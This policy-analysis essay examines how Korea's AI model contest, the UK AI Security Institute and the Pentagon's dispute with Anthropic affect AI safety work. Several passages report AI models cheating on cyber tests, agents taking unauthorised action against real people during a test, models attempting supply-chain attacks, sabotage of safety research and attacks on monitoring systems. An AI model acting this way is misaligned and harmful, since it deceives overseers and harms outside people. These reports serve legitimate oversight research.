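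In July an American data company, AfterQuery, also tried to sell teams data and methods that it said could improve their results on particular tests, according to industry sources in 서 (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the international index, investigated at the ministry's request and found no evidence that models had systematically memorised answers or been overfitted to the tests. An industry source objected that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, which cannot fully reveal how the developer trained it.

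The same problem would arise if the ministry simply gave safety more points. A company could train its model to refuse the kinds of questions in the test without addressing other dangers. Testers would need to change their questions and examine how the company trained the model.

There is little evidence on investment and hiring. An industry official told Nam that the contest had expanded the pool of AI talent and that companies had committed significant resources, but gave no figures. The ministry's August announcements gave the value of the chips it was supplying but not the teams' own spending. LG and SK Telecom may have added the public chips to their own, or used them in place of chips they would otherwise have rented. Upstage, as a start-up, probably had less planned spending for the public chips to replace.

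Scores from the two reviews can't be used for a before-and-after comparison either, because the ministry changed the mix of tests. In January LG earned 33.6 of the 40 points for benchmarks, or standard performance tests. In August no team reached 30, but given the change in tests, the drop is not evidence that the models had become worse.

Some of the clearest public safety work came from companies outside the contest. In June 2026 the telecoms company KT released 5,500 test items on safety and cultural sensitivity, covering ten countries (서, 2026, *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*). The safety institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, tested Kakao's model Kanana in South Korea's first published AI safety evaluation.

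These two examples show that Korean companies had reasons to publish safety work even without the ministry's chips. They are too few to show that companies outside the contest were more careful, and contest teams may also do safety work that they do not publicise. A fair test would compare safety staff and computing power at all these companies before and after June 2025.

### The argument over eliminations

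Motif's removal caused the largest dispute. Its model scored 47 on the international index, ahead of Upstage on 37, SK Telecom on 35 and LG on 31. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the company asked the ministry to publish detailed scores and explain the result. It also complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about 4 points in the review. The lead shrank because the 100-point index counted for only 25 points, so the complaint was in effect about the index's low weight.

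Motif had a better case on the user ratings. *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나…인프라 확보 착수* (이, 2026) reports that it earned the highest benchmark score, 24.6 points, and the lowest user score, 14.1. Its total was 65.8, so the experts gave it 27.1. Without the user ratings, Motif would have had 51.7 points and the other three teams would have averaged about 51.1, so at least one of them would have finished below it.

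Those users knew which company had made each model, and critics said a famous name could influence the ratings. The ministry replied that hiding the names would achieve little, because users could often identify a model from its responses. It also said it had agreed the criteria with the companies and announced them in advance. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the gaps between teams were very small and denied that any one part of the evaluation had been decisive. He also said the public panel's 10 points had not changed the result, which leaves open whether the professional users' 15 points did.

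Other critics objected to the reuse of judges. 최 (2026) reports in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* that five of the eight people who chose the additional team had judged earlier stages, and three of them had taken part in the review that removed Naver Cloud and NC AI. The agency running the contest promised to reconsider using the same judges repeatedly. Experience helps judges compare models, but a small group can repeat the same mistakes.

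Several academics worry about what happens to the eliminated teams. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University argues in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* that the ministry's claim to be building an industry should be judged by what these teams do in the next six months. The ministry said that Motif could apply to its other programmes but would get no special help. If an eliminated team cuts back, its safety work may stop too, and the remaining companies cannot use its methods unless it has published them.

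The ministry has accepted part of the criticism. Minister Bae Kyung-hoon asked in August whether a system designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months. In late November the contest agency said the third review would include deeper expert assessment and fairer user ratings, according to *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"* (이, 2026). The agency declined to confirm that it would hide the companies' names, but TTA was already seeking computers for a blind test.

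TTA's requirements include some useful security. The supplier must keep the model weights in a Korean data centre, cut off from the internet, and delete them after the test. It cannot be a contestant or a contestant's affiliate. These rules protect the weights only during the test. The changes that the agency described in November do not include a larger score for safety.

### A larger programme with state investment

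The government now wants a second programme because the contest's original target has become harder to reach. Lee (2026) writes in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials were particularly struck by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Bae gives cybersecurity threats as one reason to build a Korean frontier model. A dangerous capability at a foreign company has therefore become an argument for developing similar capabilities at home, and this kind of reaction can speed up an AI race.

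The new programme would start in March 2027, with the state investing 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for equity. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips and 800 billion won would pay for training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Those two items use the entire sum, so the plan has no separate budget for safety, although developers could use some of the chips for safety work. Parliament was still considering the budget in late November.

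Companies must match the government's investment with private money. This formally guarantees a private contribution, but a company could fund its share by taking money from other work, including safety. To prevent that, the government would need to know how much each company spent on safety before joining the contest and require it to keep spending at least that much.

The contest is good evidence that a ministry can attach demanding conditions to public support and enforce them, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a state builds models itself. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage kept their own managers, staff and customers, and continued to compete. Nobody had to move researchers to a government laboratory or work under military secrecy. The teams were also trying to catch up with the frontier, so they faced fewer decisions about whether to hold back a model more capable than any already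 available.

A special-purpose company would be a closer test, particularly if the state could appoint its managers or decide when to release a model. In September, officials were reportedly considering such a company for the frontier programme, but the ministry said it had not decided.

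## The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain funds a public body, the AI Security Institute, to test models built by others, whereas South Korea pays companies to build general-purpose models. The institute hires safety researchers, examines models before companies release them and funds research outside government, but it does not build frontier models. Britain supports its own AI industry separately. In a June 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that this investment came to £1.6 billion.

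The government launched the institute as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament that "security" better described the institute's focus on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised a new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, on the grounds that using frontier AI in defence creates its own security risks. The institute continued to research whether people can control AI after the name change. In April 2026, for example, it published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research.

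### Money, pay and computing power

The institute will get an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spends this over three years, and half goes on researchers who each cost £150,000 a year, it would pay for about 130 more people. The institute reports having more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024, so that would roughly double its research team.

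Most of the institute's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to adverts copied by Jobs Radar, a job board. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into a pension. For someone on £75,000 base salary plus a £70,000 technical allowance, that would be about £22,000 a year. Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI* advertised the top job at £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior researcher could earn more than a director at the bottom of the scale.

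The AI Security Institute pays lower salaries than private AI companies, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has still brought excellent technical people into government. Frontier companies can also offer shares, which may be worth more than the difference in salary.

The institute has had to change how the civil service hires. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how, in 2024, the institute asked the civil service's recruitment regulator for help competing for some of the most sought-after people in their fields. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that the institute then piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep the usual standards for interviews and oversight.

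Testers need computing power as well as staff. The AI Security Institute describes its computing resources as substantial but gives no amount. When the government set up the institute, it was also planning Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer for AI research, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The amount matters because a model can do more when it has more computing power for a task. The institute found that raising the usual limits on this computing power changed the measured abilities of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. A public tester with too little computing power could therefore conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

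### Whether it drains or trains safety staff

Several of the institute's leaders came from frontier AI companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The institute also tried to recruit people the companies might want. In 2024 Irving published an article explaining why he had joined and why other technical people should too. The same year the institute opened an office in San Francisco, partly to hire there, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, so companies now compete with several governments for these people.

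This only partly supports the view that the institute drains scarce staff from companies. Many of its researchers came from universities and non-profit organisations. Some recruits might have left their companies anyway, in which case the institute did not cause the loss. In October 2026 former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told a parliamentary committee that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

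The institute pays less than companies, so it is unlikely to start a bidding war for staff. It could still raise pay at companies by leaving them with fewer candidates, an effect Goolsbee found in defence research.

The opposite view is that the institute trains people and returns them to companies with better skills. Its job adverts allow secondments, so a company could lend it an employee and get them back. But there is clearer evidence that the institute's methods have spread than that its people have. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for testing models. In June 2026 the institute also released parts of the other software it uses for its tests. A company's safety team can use these tools without hiring anyone from the institute.

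Leung's move fits neither view, though one departure is little evidence of where the other researchers go. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was giving up her full-time roles for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

The institute's effect on company safety teams depends partly on where its researchers work afterwards. Suppose it hires 100 researchers for two years, including 40 from company safety teams. If the companies cannot replace those 40, they lose 80 years of work. Suppose all 40 then return, and 30 of the other 60 join company safety teams for three years each. The companies gain 90 years of work from the new recruits, slightly more than they lost. If only 10 of the others join, the companies gain 30 years and are 50 worse off. In both cases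 the institute gets 200 years of safety work, which may be worth more than the companies' loss. But the companies lose staff at the start and gain them later, which would be harmful if the most dangerous systems arrived in between.

To choose between the two views, a researcher would need to know each recruit's previous employer and other job offers, as well as each leaver's next employer and whether the new job involved safety. The institute could publish this information as anonymous totals. Companies would have to supply the rest, such as how long they took to fill the vacant posts and whether the replacements came from other safety teams.

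An even better test would compare people who narrowly got a job at the institute with people who narrowly missed one, as economists did with Czech companies that applied for research subsidies. If a larger share of those hired were doing safety work at AI companies five years later, that would be good evidence that the institute adds to the companies' supply of staff.

### What the institute tested and what companies changed

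OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave the institute their most advanced models to test in its first year. The institute evaluated 16 models that year, some of them already public. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. A year later it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it might pursue goals its makers had not intended. In 2026 the institute was one of a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with the institute on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

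In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities, and that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed them before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number of vulnerabilities at dozens.

This is the institute's clearest effect on company practice, but its size is uncertain. Narayan's department runs the institute, so he had a reason to present it favourably, and he did not describe any particular repair. Dozens of small faults might matter less than one method that defeats every safeguard. The companies might also have found some of the faults themselves a few weeks later. To measure the institute's contribution, someone would have to compare its reports with the companies' own lists of known faults from the same date.

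Some of its other work concerns faults that companies may be slow to look for or publicise. In February 2026 it introduced an automated way to find prompts that defeat even the best-defended models. In July it reported that models cheated in all its tests of cyber capabilities, which makes their results harder to trust. That month it also published early lessons from attacking the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their models.

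In 2026, the AI Security Institute caused an incident during a routine cyber test, when AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this and later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software or services that other people rely on. By 1 October it had tightened its security, but it acknowledged that work remained. A state that tests dangerous models needs containment at least as good as the companies', and has to spend some of its budget on it.

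On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A public tester can test competing companies' models for the same behaviour, while a company's own testers usually have full access only to their employer's models. The institute depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access, so its publication of this result is some evidence that the dependence has not stopped it from reporting unfavourable findings.

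### Whether companies then tested less

A company could respond to free government tests by cutting its own. Nobody has shown that frontier companies did this, but these companies do not publish their testing budgets. Even rising budgets would not rule it out, because the companies were growing quickly and might have spent still more on testing without the government's tests.

Companies cannot easily substitute some of the institute's work for their own. The institute can attack a company's monitoring system only if the company has built one, and the company has to pay to fix any faults the institute finds. A company could more easily rely on the institute to test whether models help with biological weapons, because it might reasonably think that government specialists do this better.

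Companies also have a reason to keep their own testers because the institute's access to their models is unreliable. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. A company that had relied on the institute's tests would have had to wait or release its model without them. If a law guaranteed access, companies could rely on the institute more safely, but they would also be more tempted to cut their own tests.

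Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic twice declined to submit a model within a month. This offers a possible way to measure whether the institute's tests replace the company's own testing or add to it. If Anthropic's staff spent more time testing those models than similar models that the institute had examined, the institute's tests had probably been replacing some of the company's work. If they spent the same time, the tests had probably been an addition. The comparison would need internal records, and it could mislead because a company might not change its testing plans for what could be a brief interruption.

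### Grants for alignment research

The institute also pays outsiders to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, a consortium of funders, announced grants to 60 projects and said that, with new partners, it would distribute up to £27 million. If the whole sum went to those 60, the average grant would be £450,000. An earlier scheme for research on the wider social effects of AI made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, so it cost at most £4 million.

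The partners' contributions suggest that public funding is crowding in private money, but their total could easily overstate the effect. Suppose, for example, that the state provides £18 million and companies provide £9 million. Each public pound seems to bring in 50 pence of private money. If the companies would have given £6 million to outside alignment researchers anyway, the project has brought in only £3 million, or 17 pence per public pound. If they took the other £3 million from their own alignment teams, the project has brought in no new money, although the results might be more widely available.

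Alignment research helps every developer, so it is a good candidate for shared funding. Grants to universities can also increase the supply of safety researchers without taking anyone from a company, if they bring in people from other fields, such as mathematicians. A grant that pays for an established safety researcher to continue may add very little to that supply.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against becoming a research funder because they consider its technical staff its most critical asset and do not want them overstretched. In addition to its £27 million, the Alignment Project requires experts to judge grant applications, which takes time they could spend on testing. The institute may still gain from learning what outside researchers can do.

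OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a much larger contribution to a different public project, a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is spending £100 million on the laboratory, and the companies' contribution is up to £200 million in credits for using their models. As with the Genesis Mission, the credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value. They will support biological defence, so they will not necessarily make the companies' models safer.

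### Access that others can withdraw

The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. This seemed to matter little until 2026, because the leading companies cooperated. On 24 September that year, Politico reported that the White House wanted American agencies to finish their own reviews before British testers saw new models. The aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

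The request lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Washington then again let American developers share models with the institute before release. Even an interruption this short could cover the whole period in which outsiders get to test a model.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop their release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not oblige a company to report incidents, or to act when the institute judges a model more dangerous than the company does. A company can therefore accept the institute's help with small fixes and ignore a warning that would delay a launch.

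A British law would solve only part of this problem. As the committee acknowledges, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but if the American government forbade the company to share the model, the company might delay the British launch. The institute would then learn nothing about the model while people elsewhere used it.

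The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has suggested going further than pre-release tests by having independent experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He was responding partly to a letter in which the institute's directors warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Experts inside a company could watch a model during training and see how the company uses it before release, which a tester with a few weeks' access cannot do. But they would have to come from the same small pool of safety researchers, and they would still need permission to enter without new laws in the companies' home countries.

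## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and plans for government shares

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a customer of Anthropic, so it had more influence over the company than Britain's testers, who can only ask for cooperation. In early 2026 the Pentagon used that influence to demand fewer limits on Anthropic's Claude models.

### Two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic obtained a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. The military used special versions of the model, named Claude Gov, under looser terms than the public's. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example,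 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. His objection to autonomous weapons was therefore partly an engineering judgement, like the one a safety team makes before a release, while his objection to surveillance had more to do with civil liberties.

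Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials in January to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage limits. Lin points out that these threats conflict, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential.

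Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

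### Whether Claude was a security risk

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not see the military's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government did not rebut this evidence. By August it had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

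The government then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company might secretly build its own moral views into a model before delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude, but no test covers everything a model might do, so the worry is reasonable. However, it applies to every AI supplier, and Anthropic had been unusually open about the limits it wanted.

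The appeals court gave more weight to Claude's refusals. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, and the D.C. Circuit wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The incident that the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

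The court also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned this use in a conversation with a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude. Anthropic has also denied ever wanting a role in operational decisions.

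The ruling could affect safety work unrelated to weapons. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the court accepted such training as part of the evidence that a supplier threatens national security. A company that wants defence contracts therefore has a reason to build a separate government model that refuses less, as Anthropic had already done. The company then has to guard that model more closely than the public version, because it would be more useful to a thief.

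### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in California. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to temporarily block the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

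On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps and that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

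On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. The law in that case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the courts could reach different conclusions about the definition without contradicting each other. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought even this broader law did not authorise the designation.

The courts contradict each other on whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. According to the majority, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract and acted only when it refused a term. A month earlier, Lin had in effect answered the same argument, noting that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two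 years while officials praised the company, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei criticised the government in public.

Timing alone cannot show whether the penalty was a response to Amodei's criticism or to his refusal, because his statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he had already tied the penalty to the contract term. The breadth of the penalty supports Lin, because if the Pentagon only wanted a supplier without restrictions, it had no need to stop defence contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

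Anthropic's lawyer similarly argued at the hearing in May that the government could simply have bought something else, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had offered to help the government switch. The best reply is that even if the government stopped buying Claude directly, Claude would still be in products that contractors supply to the military. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) supports the government's case, arguing that a company may decline military work, but that a vital supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

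Under the majority's reasoning, a company can safely campaign for a law against autonomous weapons, but the government can exclude it for insisting on the same limit in a contract. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even if they show no hostility. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

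The case was still open in November. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling struck down the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal.

### What other companies signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on important automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also says it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk, and asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms.

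Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon on 27 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, Google must help change its safety settings if the government asks, and has no right to veto lawful military decisions.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
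| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | The AI "shouldn't" do mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | AI may not direct weapons independently where law or policy requires human control | The AI "shouldn't" be used without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety settings | Anthropic cannot change a delivered model | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them on request |

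OpenAI's limit on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only where a law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so a later change would not weaken the limit. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but not for its general references to law and policy. *All Lawful Use* describes how observers speculated after OpenAI's announcement that its safeguards must be weaker than Anthropic's. On 2 March OpenAI added the wording on domestic surveillance.

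OpenAI's limits may be easier to enforce in one respect, because its models run only in the cloud, where it operates its own safety systems and can check for violations. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow its stricter terms.

This also makes Michael's security argument harder to accept. He feared that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation, but a company that runs and updates safety systems in the cloud seems better able to interfere. The Pentagon may have cared more about who had the final say over lawful uses than about technical control.

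xAI has also agreed to supply models for classified work. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* says its terms, like OpenAI's, resemble Google's. By 1 May eight companies had signed agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). They included OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Nvidia. Michael said it had been irresponsible to rely on one partner.

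The designation may not have caused these companies to accept the terms. Hegseth had already required those terms in January, and he told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The new agreements do weaken each company's bargaining position, because the Pentagon can turn to the others if one refuses. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use less capable models.

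### Protests and published rules

More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking the company to reject the classified contract, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the contract the day the letter appeared. The employees' main safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, was that Google could not monitor its AI on networks cut off from the internet.

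Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the contract's "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (quoted in Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). About a week later, DeepMind workers in Britain began a union campaign (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). These protests show that some of the staff a careful company most needs objected strongly, but not how many left or whether those who left worked on safety.

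Google had removed a passage on weapons from its published AI principles before the letter, so the April contract did not prompt that change. The company still kept some limits. After an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. A company can apparently still turn down a whole project more easily than it can restrict a product it has agreed to supply.

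Before the talks failed, Anthropic itself offered to drop most of its restrictions on military use, which was the clearest change in a company's rules.

### What the designation cost

Lin's ruling documents several immediate effects. The Treasury and other agencies stopped using Claude, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. Trade associations told the court that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, though their members had an interest in stressing the harm.

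The largest figures are Anthropic's predictions of what it could lose if the full ban stood: 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. Lin's injunction in March prevented a proper test of these predictions. The designation was dangerous because it threatened Anthropic's business with its other customers. By the third quarter, the entire $200 million contract was worth little more than a day of Anthropic's sales.

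A smaller developer would find it harder to resist. If a company with $500 million in annual revenue earned $100 million from the Pentagon and another $150 million from defence contractors, a similar ban could cost it half its revenue. It might give up a safety limit long before anyone threatened a ban, and outsiders would never hear about the negotiation.

It is harder to establish whether other companies have become more timid. Thirty-eight people who work on AI at major companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, predicts that the appeals ruling will leave contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Both are informed predictions, but neither identifies a safety measure that a company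 dropped because of the case.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon nevertheless reaffirmed the designation in June. In October, while waiting for the court, Anthropic joined the companies pledging credits to the Genesis Mission. A company with a very capable model can apparently keep working with some parts of the government during a dispute with another.

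### Whether the state makes companies more responsible

Before the dispute, the Pentagon probably made Anthropic more careful in some ways. It vetted the company for a high security clearance, approved Claude for use with sensitive government data and tested new versions before using them. A commercial customer would rarely demand as much. The Pentagon has reason to require these checks because they protect its own information and operations.

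The two disputed limits mainly protected other people, such as Americans whom an agency might watch or civilians whom a weapon might mistake for soldiers. The Pentagon wanted to make those judgements itself. There is a democratic case for that, since a government, unlike Amodei, can be voted out. But the Pentagon's position also means that state involvement will not reliably strengthen precautions that get in the way of what the state wants to do.

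The dispute is weaker evidence about other safety work. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to stop testing for biological weapons or to spend less on alignment research, and it might welcome more of both. A government could also set stricter limits than companies do. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons, for instance, every contract that allows "all lawful uses" would exclude them.

### Proposals for government shares

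On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government, already a customer of AI companies, might also take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument days earlier, and describes growing hostility to AI among Trump's own supporters. Trump presented the idea as a way to share the industry's wealth, and said on 10 June that he would invite 12 to 15 executives to discuss it.

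Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes reports from early July that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The reports describe the offer as an attempt to reduce political pressure. The stake was still only a proposal on 9 July, and Techdirt names no other company that had offered shares by then.

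The federal government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, and a 5 per cent stake in what remains would add only about 4 percentage points. This weakens one worry about such a stake, that the government would go easy on a company whose profits it shared. If a safety rule cost OpenAI $10 billion in value, the government would lose $500 million on its shares, which is small compared with the damage a serious accident could do.

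A stake in one company creates a more specific conflict of interest. The government can suspend a company's model, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 that June. If a suspension moved $20 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI, a government with 5 per cent of OpenAI alone would gain $1 billion. A government with 5 per cent of both would gain nothing, so equal stakes would remove the reason to favour one company. Equal stakes would also give the government a financial reason to oppose a rule that slowed the whole industry, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had a reason to protect nuclear power.

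Owning shares in an AI company could also make a government more watchful, because it would share the embarrassment of an accident. It might use its position to ask for safety information. But a small shareholder has no automatic right to see internal tests, and the government could require that information by law without owning shares. Shares would help more if they came with a board seat or an agreed right to inspect.

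### Ownership and bailouts

Techdirt also asks who would bear the losses if the AI market fell. The government could afford to lose the value of shares it received as a gift, but owning part of a failing company would make it harder to let that company collapse. Trump has suggested giving the stakes to the public. If OpenAI's 5 per cent were divided equally among about 340 million Americans, each person's share would be worth roughly $125, which is probably too little to make voters demand a rescue. Shares in a dozen companies could create more pressure for a rescue.

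Like the cap on nuclear liability, the expectation of a rescue could make a company less careful well before anything went wrong. Imagine that rushing a release has a 90 per cent chance of earning a company $30 billion and a 10 per cent chance of costing it $400 billion. On average the company would lose $13 billion by rushing, so it should wait. If it expects the government to cover half of any loss, it would expect to gain $7 billion on average, which gives it a reason to rush.

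A government could reduce this danger by ruling out rescues when it takes the shares, though companies and lenders might not believe it. It could also make any help conditional on safety, for example by refusing to cover losses from a model that the company released without outside testing. A government could make either promise without owning shares, and one that depends on a company for defence might feel pressure to rescue it even if it owned none.

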